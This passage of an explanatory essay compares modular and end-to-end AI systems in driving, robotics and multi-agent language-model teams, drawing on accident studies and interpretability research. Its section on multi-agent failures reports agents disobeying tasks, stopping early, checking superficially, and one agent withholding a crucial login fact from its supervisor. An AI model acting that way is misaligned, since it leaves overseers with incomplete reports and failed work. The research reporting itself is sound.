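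The components pass one another learned vectors, but each also produces a readable output and has its own training labels. The team trained tracking and mapping first, for six passes through the data, because this made training more stable. It then trained everything together for 20 more passes. The table compares three versions on recorded drives.

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Rate of planned collisions |
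|---|---|---|
| Shared network with a separate output for each task | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planner with no intermediate tasks | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All five tasks connected and trained jointly | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The planner with no intermediate tasks is the purest end-to-end model of the three, and its planned paths led to collisions nearly twice as often as the full system's. UniAD is therefore evidence for both joint training and letting people choose the intermediate tasks. It also includes a hand-written optimisation step that moves the network's proposed path away from areas forecast to be occupied. In a separate test, this step lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but moved the path about 7 cm further from the human driver's.

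The table doesn't measure what joint training adds to a chain of separately trained components, because none of these versions is such a chain. *UniTeD* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Moving from separate to unified perception and planning added 2.8 points on PDMS, a composite driving score. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to both a wider flow of information and less build-up of errors, but a single comparison of this kind can't show how much each contributed.

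UniAD's tracker scored slightly below a dedicated one (0.359 against 0.378 on a standard measure). Hu and colleagues accept this because tracking is there to serve planning. In some scenes the planned path stayed sensible even though the tracker had missed an object, so the planner must have used information that the readable output left out. This is good for driving, but an inspector who read only the list of tracked objects would misunderstand why the car moved as it did.

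All these results come from open-loop tests, in which the car never carries out its plan, so nobody reacts to it and the planner's small errors have no consequences. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that UniAD had not been demonstrated in a closed loop, where each action changes what the car sees next. The open-loop results show that UniAD planned paths more like a human driver's, which is weaker evidence than safer driving would be.

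### Sutton's bitter lesson

The broadest argument for end-to-end training comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision later replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks.

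Sutton gives the same explanation in each case. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning improve as more of it becomes available. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice they compete for researchers' time.

Elluswamy places Tesla "on the right side of the bitter lesson". Waymo's partial agreement is more telling, because Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry's early systems had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and at scale this became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant.

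Still, Sutton's examples are mostly tasks with a clear score, where mistakes do little harm. A program can lose a million games of Go in training without hurting anyone. His lesson also concerns how well systems eventually perform, which isn't enough for a builder who must show beforehand that failures will be rare. It doesn't require a single model either, since the chess program of 1997 hardly used learning. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the lesson stops applying. It surely doesn't apply to comparing a dose with a limit, because the arithmetic is already exact and more computation can't improve it.

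### How many examples each method needs

Extra information helps only if the model has enough examples to learn how to use it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples when failures must be extremely rare. Both worked at Mobileye, which had a commercial stake in the answer, but readers can check their proof.

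Some systems must fail on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs. As with airliners, confirming such a low failure rate by testing the system as a single unit takes many trials, on the order of 1/ε examples. Training an end-to-end system probably takes far more examples.

Now suppose harm follows only if several things go wrong on the same input. For example, a car may hit the vehicle ahead only if its camera and its radar both miss it. Call these events z₁ to z_T. The paper assumes that they are approximately independent:

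P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≤ c × P(zₜ)

This means that the earlier failures make the next one at most c times as likely. The chance of all of them together is then at most cᵀ times the product of their separate chances. Testers can estimate each chance from the same m examples. If p̂ₜ is the share of examples on which zₜ occurred, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(all occur) ≤ ∏ c × [p̂ₜ + √(2p̂ₜL/m) + 4L/m], where L = ln(T/δ)

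Suppose neither the camera nor the radar misses a vehicle in a million examples. With c = 1.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on both missing the same vehicle is about 1 in 4 billion. A tester who treats the system as a single unit that passed the same million examples gets a bound of only about 1 in 83,000.

This gain depends on c being close to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend that assumption in a related example, where the two events are missing a vehicle and that vehicle being dangerously close. Close vehicles are easier to detect, so the second event should make the first less likely. The case for camera and radar is weaker, because an overturned lorry might confuse both. If the camera misses 1 vehicle in 100,000 overall but 1 in 10 of those the radar misses, c is 10,000. To measure c, testers must find how often the camera also misses the vehicles that the radar misses. These vehicles are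 so rare that confirming a value near 1 takes about as many examples as testing the whole system directly.

The theorem is also a better argument for redundancy than for dividing a system into components. It covers events that must all happen before there is harm, whereas in a chain such as the prescription checker a single failure can be enough. It would apply equally to two end-to-end models with different sensors if either one could trigger the brakes. But Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that letting any of three sensors trigger the brakes triples the chance of unnecessary braking. For the complete car, the proof also assumes that the chance of an accident is close to zero when every component has worked, which engineers who study whole systems would dispute.

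Newer theory studies models that reach an answer by repeating one learned step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* and its successors compare how many training examples such a model needs when trainers supply every intermediate step and when they supply only the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if trainers supply every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, provided the family of possible step rules is not too flexible. If they supply only final answers, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

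*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a limit on this disadvantage. For M steps and a permitted error of ε, final-answer training needs at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as step-by-step training needs to reach an error of ε/24. With ten steps and 1% error, that factor is 40,000, so the limit still allows a large disadvantage.

Training only on final answers can also take fewer examples than training on each step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which a single step is hard to learn, but two steps in a row always lead to the same answer whatever the input, so learning to predict the answer takes no examples. Driving may have milder cases. If a car should stop for any animal in the road, it doesn't need to learn to identify the species.

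Counting training examples ignores their cost. A team training separate components may have to pay people to mark every vehicle and lane, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that end-to-end training avoids this. Human drivers produce the outputs the model needs to learn as they drive. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet could record 500 years of driving a day, though most of it is too dull to be worth collecting.

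### What the companies say they build

By 2026 the leading companies' self-driving systems were more alike than their slogans made them sound. Tesla describes a single network that takes video from eight cameras, along with audio, speed and navigation instructions, and outputs the car's next action. Wayve, a British company, took a similar position when it started in 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that robotics companies then divided driving into perception, planning, mapping and control, and largely engineered each by hand. Wayve now has one model that drives different vehicles in different countries, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Nissan plans to use the model, but the carmaker's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu of Reuters that it is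 "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges sensor data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains these components jointly, and they exchange learned vectors. They also output objects and road layout in a readable form, and a separate layer checks every proposed path. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has said that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not whether it has modules.

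In August 2026 Waymo argued that pure end-to-end driving is unsafe at scale. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president for onboard software, said that such systems had not met the company's safety standard. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives figures. Axios notes that strict standards benefit the company with the longest record, and that Waymo's experience strengthens its argument but doesn't settle the debate.

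Mobileye stays closest to using separate components. It develops sensing, planning and acting independently and adds RSS, a set of safety rules that are hand-written rather than learned. Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* acknowledges that end-to-end AI can be highly adaptable, but calls its decisions hard to interpret, validate or modify. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Mobileye is also adding a slower layer for reasoning about context. This brings its design closer to Waymo's. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) likewise recommends a middle path between modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning.

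These hybrids recover some of the benefits of separate components. Waymo's engineers can test its fast component alone by comparing the objects it reports with those actually in the scene. Tesla can also have its network produce a 3D reconstruction or a written explanation, but Elluswamy says that engineers can detach these outputs when the car drives. The outputs help with debugging after a failure, but a checker in the car can't use them while they are detached.

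Waymo's checking layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but it isn't the simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It is itself based on AI and uses reinforcement learning, so engineers can't assure all of it line by line. It can still prevent accidents, but how many depends on how often the driver and the checker are wrong about the same scene, just as with the camera and the radar.

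### What crash records can show

Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Elluswamy reports that Teslas using the self-driving software travel at least twice as far between collisions as Teslas driven manually. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things. Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, while most Teslas using the software have an owner ready to take over. Wayve's record would be just as hard to compare. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* notes that every car in that service has a safety driver, whereas Waymo runs driverless in 14 American cities.

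Independent researchers with complete crash reports could establish whether Waymo's and Tesla's fleets each crash less often than people driving on similar roads. Establishing this for deaths would take longer, since the test requires 275 million miles and Waymo has driven 200 million. But the researchers couldn't attribute the result to the architecture, because Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo also trains its components jointly, so its record is partly evidence for joint training.

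### From cars to robots

Robot builders are making a similar change. A traditional robot has separate components to perceive its surroundings, plan a movement and control the motors. A robot foundation model, a large network trained on many tasks, can turn camera images, often combined with an instruction, into movement. Elluswamy presents Tesla's driving network as the basis for the company's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla also uses the same simulator for its cars and Optimus. The simulator is a network that predicts the next video frames from the current ones and an action, and Elluswamy showed it generating scenes of a robot walking indoors and opening a drawer.

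The information-loss argument may be even stronger here than on the road, because nobody could list in advance everything about a kitchen that matters to a robot. But the evidence is weaker, because a generated video shows that the network can predict how an opening drawer looks, but doesn't show that a robot can open one safely.

Thirumalai's main safety concern applies to any machine that moves. He told Axios that even the largest models still hallucinate, and that a machine in the physical world can't just start over after a mistake. Understanding AI adds that models of this type can respond slowly and unpredictably, misjudge where objects are, or overlook them.

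Guards are also harder to write for a household robot than for a car. A car's guard can test a path against traffic law and the positions of other vehicles, but no comparable set of rules exists for work in a kitchen. A limit on gripping force that suits a jar lid would be too high for a child's hand, so the guard again depends on learned perception to identify what the robot is holding.

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part because engineers can't stage every rare event on real roads. Tesla tests its driving network inside the learned simulator. He argues that the two can check each other because Tesla trains them differently and gives the simulator information that the driving network lacks. But Tesla trains both on shared data, so an event missing from that data could also be missing from the test.

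### A comparison for one task

To settle the matter for a single task, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in architecture. Every version would get the same sensors, recordings, amount of computing power and checker. Four versions would cover each combination of two choices: whether the interface carries hand-chosen fields or learned vectors, and whether the components train separately or jointly. Researchers could then measure the harm from lost information separately from the benefit of joint training. A fifth version would have no intermediate tasks.

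The researchers would run each version in a closed-loop simulation, where other drivers react, and would also measure how long it waits, because a car can avoid crashes by never pulling out. If one version collides once in 10,000 turns and another twice, testing each on about 235,000 turns would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would then repeat the experiment with more training data. If Sutton is right, the versions with less hand-built structure should improve relative to the others as data and computation grow. Mobileye's argument implies that versions with more hand-chosen structure will do better while data are scarce. Final tests would show whether the ranking holds on real roads.

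Counting collisions would still not measure how well the engineers understand what they built, which is the main reason for choosing components that people understand. Before each round, the engineers who built each version should therefore write down the situations in which they expect it to fail. If the engineers who built the version with hand-chosen fields predict its failures no better than the others predict theirs, the readable interface has not given them the understanding they wanted, at least for this turn.

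## The case that safety belongs to the whole system

Even if the engineers in the left-turn experiment understood every component and predicted each one's failures correctly, the car could still surprise them because of how its components affect one another. The view that safety belongs to the whole system is older than machine learning and grew out of studies of accidents in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and chemicals.

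### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are normal in systems that combine two properties, and will eventually happen however careful the operators are. The first property is complex interactions, which means that the parts affect one another in ways operators can't easily see or foresee. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads quickly and leaves people little time to act.

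The trading firm Knight Capital had such a system in August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new code used a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on an old trading program and still did on the eighth server. The old program kept sending orders because engineers had years earlier moved the function that signaled when an order was complete. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old program too. Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts.

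Perrow's argument is not a case against building systems from parts. By his standards the prescription checker is fairly safe, because prescriptions pass through it in one direction and a doubtful one can wait for a pharmacist.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that parts can cause an accident together even when each one meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999.

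The lander had a sensor on each leg to detect touchdown, and its software was supposed to shut down the engines when a sensor reported contact. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and engineers knew from tests that the jolt could make the sensors briefly report contact. The software was already reading the sensors by then because its designers wanted to keep the processor's workload steady. It stored the false report. At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor data and, in all likelihood, shut down the engines because of the stored report. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators could only call this the most probable cause.

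The legs unfolded correctly, and the sensors behaved as they had in tests. The programmers followed their written requirements, which didn't mention the false signals. A test of the whole lander could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and engineers didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

An assessor who judged each part of the lander against its own specification could have correctly given each one a high c, the probability that it has no fault. Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that engineers must first settle what the system has to do, and that this step went wrong for the lander. Leveson argues that they can't settle it one part at a time. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the commands that control the system. Analysts ask whether each command could cause harm if it is missing, comes at the wrong moment or lasts too long.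 For the lander, they would have to ask what could make the software shut down the engines too early.

### When a better component makes the system worse

Machine learning adds another way for parts to interfere. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". A learned model weighs its inputs against one another, so a change in one can make the weights on all the others wrong. Suppose a model predicts delivery times from a traffic estimate and a list of roadworks. If the traffic estimate starts to take roadworks into account, the model counts their effect twice until someone retrains it.

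Sculley and colleagues also warned about correction cascades, in which a team builds a second component to correct the output of the first. The correction depends on the first component continuing to make the same mistakes.

The prescription checker could develop this problem even if no part of its grammar is learned. Suppose the pharmacy also stocks Velorin, a fictional drug with a permitted dose of 0.2 to 5 mg. Doctors always write the dose with one decimal place, but the recogniser regularly misses the decimal point and reads 2.5 mg as 25 mg. The builder adds a grammar rule that divides every Velorin dose by ten, which corrects these errors.

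A year later the pharmacy installs a better recogniser that reads 2.5 mg correctly. The grammar still divides by ten and passes on 0.25 mg. The limit check accepts this because it is a permitted dose, and the patient gets a tenth of the medicine prescribed. The system handled Velorin slips correctly when the recogniser misread them all, and now it gets every one wrong. The recogniser still sends the grammar a line of text, so a check of the interface's format would find nothing wrong. Once somebody notices the error, however, the builder can find the rule and delete it in minutes.

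Learned components can be harder to repair. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies "self-defeating improvements", in which a model does better on its own test but a later model that uses its output does worse, even after engineers have retrained the later model on the new output.

Their test system locates cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One model estimates disparity, the distance an object shifts between the left and right images. A simple program converts disparity into depth and builds a cloud of 3D points, which goes to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. With d for disparity, Z for depth and C for a constant that depends on the cameras,

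Z = C / d

so a small disparity error Δd causes a depth error of about Z²Δd / C. The same disparity error therefore causes 16 times as much depth error for a car 40 metres away as for one 10 metres away.

Wu and colleagues trained one version of the disparity model to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error. The second had the lower disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained two detector designs on each version's output. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for locating objects in three dimensions.

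| Detector | First disparity model | "Improved" disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth also dropped, from 50.5 to 48.3, when the team scored positions as seen from above.

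Most of the cars were far away, which probably explains the car results. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where errors in disparity matter most. Distance alone can't explain the pedestrian results, because the team scored only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on more distant pedestrians, whose points had probably become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the team trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved model raised both designs' scores, from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

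Perfect disparity raised every score a great deal, so better input isn't harmful in general. The trouble came from testing the disparity model for the wrong kind of accuracy. Its builders couldn't decide what counted as an improvement by looking at their component alone, because to choose a better test they would have needed to know how far away the detectors' targets were.

Changes can also interact. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself while in use. In one run it accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision didn't restore the balance.

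### Causes that components share

A guard or a backup helps little if it fails from the same cause as the component it covers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A business with a backup computer gained little if both machines received the update.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that each of two components fails, and β the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. Then

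P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two components each fail once in 1,000 demands and 5% of failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands. With no shared cause, they would fail together once in a million demands. If each component were ten times as reliable, joint failure in the first case would be only about ten times rarer, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

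In the prescription checker, the limit check and the proposed check of tablet strengths could both take their figures from one supplier's drug file. If the supplier confuses Tessamol with another drug, both checks will use the wrong figures. A builder can find the shared source by tracing where each table comes from. Shared weaknesses are harder to find in learned models, which may have trained on the same data or started from the same base model. Wu and colleagues also construct an example in which an improved model makes exactly the same predictions as its neighbour. The model that combines the two then does worse, because it has lost the information their differences provided.

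### Whether separate parts make faults easier to find

Builders of modular systems often say that such systems are easier to debug because people can inspect each component's output. That is true of the prescription checker as first described. If it gives a wrong verdict, a pharmacist can compare each intermediate result with the slip and find the first wrong one in at most four checks. This works because every intermediate result is clearly right or wrong.

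In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied an image captioning system with one component to detect what was in the picture, one to compose captions and one to rank them. Errors could spread, grow or disappear between components, so nobody could tell from a bad caption which component to fix. The team had people correct one component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system and measured whether the captions improved. This method tests a repair before anybody builds it, but it takes a lot of human work.

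More recent studies look at teams of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves. Each agent is a language model with instructions, a record of the conversation and often some tools. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven such systems. Experts read about 150 of the logs and listed 14 kinds of failure, in a classification called MAST. Three annotators applied the final definitions with an agreement of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model whose agreement with the experts was 0.77 then labelled the full collection.

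| MAST category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping early, checking superficially |

In one log, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read documentation saying the username was a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. It tried the email address, reported that the login had failed, and asked for the correct details. The task failed after repeated attempts.

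Cemri and colleagues compare teams of AI agents to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. They are less pessimistic than Perrow, and cite research on organisations with very good safety records as evidence that sound design can prevent such failures. They tested two changes to ChatDev, a simulated software company, while keeping the same language model. Clarifying the agents' roles raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

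This supports the view that the arrangement of the parts matters, but the label "system design" overstates the case. The category includes disobeying the task, which Cemri and colleagues acknowledge may be a weakness of the model. In MetaGPT, another of the systems, GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures in this category than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so current systems may fail in different proportions.

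MAST classifies failures, but a builder also needs to know which agent to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 184 failures from 127 systems and tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step responsible. They call an error decisive if correcting it and continuing correctly from there would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

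Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the logs of a carefully hand-built system, no method identified the right step more than 8.77% of the time. Newer language models may well do better, although *DCFA* (2026) still calls explaining these failures a research gap.

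Deciding what to blame for a failure would still be difficult with a stronger model, because correcting any of several steps might have saved the task. Choosing the earliest is only a convention. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes can interact. For agents with private memories, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

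Some evidence suggests that builders could anticipate such failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which a chain of agents gave a confident probability because later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found real evidence. The paper suggests that a system's configuration may be enough to predict which failures are likely, but its case studies cover only a few forecasts.

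These studies are good evidence that dividing a task doesn't by itself make faults easy to find. They are weaker evidence against building systems from components that people understand, because all their agents are language models that communicate mostly in free text.

### Why explanations of parts may not add up

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each component of an agent system doesn't explain the whole system, for three reasons. First, explanations of different components have no common scale. One may be a map of important pixels, another a list of important words and another a log of actions. Second, an error may become visible only many steps after it occurs. A misperception at one step may limit the agent's reasoning two steps later, then lead it to choose the wrong tool, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Third,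 a system that serves many users at once produces thousands of partial explanations, which engineers must sort by request before they can find the cause of a failure.

Zhu and colleagues also criticise the use of SHAP, a popular method that credits each input according to how much it adds to different combinations of the others. Applying SHAP to the prescription checker would involve 16 combinations of its four components. Only the complete set produces a verdict, so each component would get a quarter of the credit, however good or bad it was.

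Zhu and colleagues present an argument without experimental evidence, and it applies much more to some systems than to others. The checker's components exchange text and numbers that a pharmacist can read, no output feeds back into an earlier component, and errors are independent of one another. An agent that browses the web, stores notes and acts on them later lacks all three properties.

### Contracts and loose coupling

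One reply is to write a contract for every interface, stating what a component may assume about its input (A) and what it guarantees about its output (G). If each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption (G₁ implies A₂, and so on), and the last guarantee implies safety, then the whole system is safe.

A contract for the recogniser could require it to output every number exactly as written, including the decimal point. The old recogniser would have broken that contract on every Velorin slip. The builder would then have put the division by ten inside the recogniser component, and replacing the recogniser would have removed the correction too. This applies Parnas's advice to hide each design decision in one module.

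Software can enforce some contracts. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a system of language-model agents, when it ran on a fairly small model. Output in the wrong format caused 53% of its failures on a test of general knowledge and 57% on a mathematics test. A format check would catch such errors, but it wouldn't have helped the phone agent, whose messages were well formed but left out the one fact that mattered. For this reason, Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats are enough.

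Wu and colleagues suggest tighter interfaces for learned models. For example, a classifier could be required to report calibrated confidence, so that when it reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. This limits how much replacing the classifier can change what later models receive. But a contract protects a system only if its builders have written down everything the next component relies on, and Wu and colleagues point out that learned models lack an explicit specification. The last guarantee must also imply safety, which the Mars lander's requirements did not, because the programmers could satisfy them and still lose the lander.

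Another reply is loose coupling, arranging the parts so that a problem in one doesn't immediately affect the others. The pharmacy could try its new recogniser on 1% of slips and have a person compare its verdicts with the old system's before using it on the rest. The Velorin error would soon appear, since it affects every slip for that drug. But a trial of 1,000 slips would probably miss an error that affects one slip in 10,000. Loose coupling also works only if the system can wait, and a car in the middle of a junction can't.

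Builders also need to know where they can safely divide a system. Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems gave an informal answer, and *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical one for models that simulate an environment. In one example, an agent moves on a grid. Left and right commands affect only its horizontal position, and up and down commands affect only its vertical position, so two small models can replace a large one. For a 100 by 100 grid, the large model needs 10,000 states and the small ones need 100 each. The method covers only networks in which outputs never influence later inputs, so it excludes the feedback loops that worry Zhu and colleagues.

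### Combining evidence and explanations

Even with good contracts, builders still have to combine evidence about each part into evidence about the system. Adding up doubts, as described earlier, is a cautious way to do this. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes more detailed rules that software can apply whenever a component changes. Each safety claim is stored as a record of the property, its measured value, the measurement method, the evidence and the conditions. One set of rules updates a claim when a component changes, another combines claims about several components, and a third makes a general claim depend on more basic ones.

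Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and its owner adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. Software calculates a new accuracy of

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the collection, but users may not consult all documents equally often. If half their questions draw on the new documents, the relevant figure is 0.875.

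Another of Zhao's examples combines two models by vote. One stays accurate on 80% of inputs under attack and the other on 60%, and Zhao's "conservative" rule gives the pair 60%. But if the pair is right only when both models are, the true figure could be as low as 40%, because their errors may fall on different inputs. Using these rules therefore requires knowing how the components' errors overlap, which is often the hardest thing to find out. Zhao uses the chatbot to illustrate the workflow and adds monitoring after release. In the example, an error rate above 3% alerts engineers, and one above 4% restores the previous version.

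Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, address the objection that explanations don't add up. They describe a system as a wiring diagram plus the function that each component performs. An explanation passes their test if someone could use it to rebuild the component. If f is the component and f̂ the version rebuilt from its explanation, then for every component

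d(f, f̂) ≤ ε

where d measures the difference in behaviour and ε is the largest difference the person will accept. If ε is zero, connecting the rebuilt components according to the diagram reproduces the whole system. The pixel maps and word lists that Zhu and colleagues discuss fail this test, since nobody could rebuild a neural network from them. The two papers are therefore compatible: partial explanations don't add up, but complete ones do.

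"Stop any dose outside the range in the table" explains the limit check almost completely. "Finds the dose and frequency" explains the grammar less completely, because a grammar rebuilt from that description would lack the Velorin rule. No short description would let anyone rebuild the recogniser.

If ε is above zero, small differences can grow. If four components run in a chain, and each is off by at most ε and can double any error it receives, the final result could be off by 15ε. The test also depends on which inputs people use to measure the difference, so an explanation that holds for ordinary slips may fail on unusual ones. Gauderis and colleagues add that a person can't work through all the interactions if the wiring diagram is too large.

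An explanation that meets these conditions tells an engineer what the software will do, but safety also depends on the people who use it. Pharmacists who have seen the checker catch every error for a year may stop reading the slips, and a change that makes the checker more accurate could then let more errors through overall. To find out whether this happens, the pharmacy would have to study the checker and the pharmacists together.

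## Does choosing a simple model cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that builders should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and use interpretable models instead when a decision can seriously harm someone. She claims that in many such cases they would lose no accuracy.

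### Why an added explanation can mislead

A common way to explain an opaque model is to train a simpler model to imitate it. If the two always agreed, the simpler model could replace the opaque one, so the opaque model is needed only if they sometimes disagree. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a formula that includes race can match the scores of a tool that never uses it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a tool, but outsiders can't check because its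 formula is a trade secret.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people make a typing error in 1% of entries, 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a model with three inputs, the figure is 3%.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), a team that included Rudin, tested whether a much simpler model could match COMPAS. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* they describe CORELS, a program that looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

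(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the accuracy the builder will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards whole groups of lists once it can prove that none will beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no list made from the same conditions does better on the training data. The builder then knows that a poor result comes from this type of model or its inputs, not from the search.

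From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

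On people left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. These are averages over ten ways of dividing the data, with a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the half-point lead is no evidence that the lists are better.

COMPAS isn't a learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin believes that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula with 130 inputs, but it is weak evidence about complex machine learning. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a better comparison. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests too.

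All of these models make a wrong prediction for one person in three. But anyone who reads the rule list can see what to object to. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and it ignores how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS also ignores the current charge, but many judges may not know that.

### A medical example

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of ten models trained to identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had had a heart attack. About 5.7% had.

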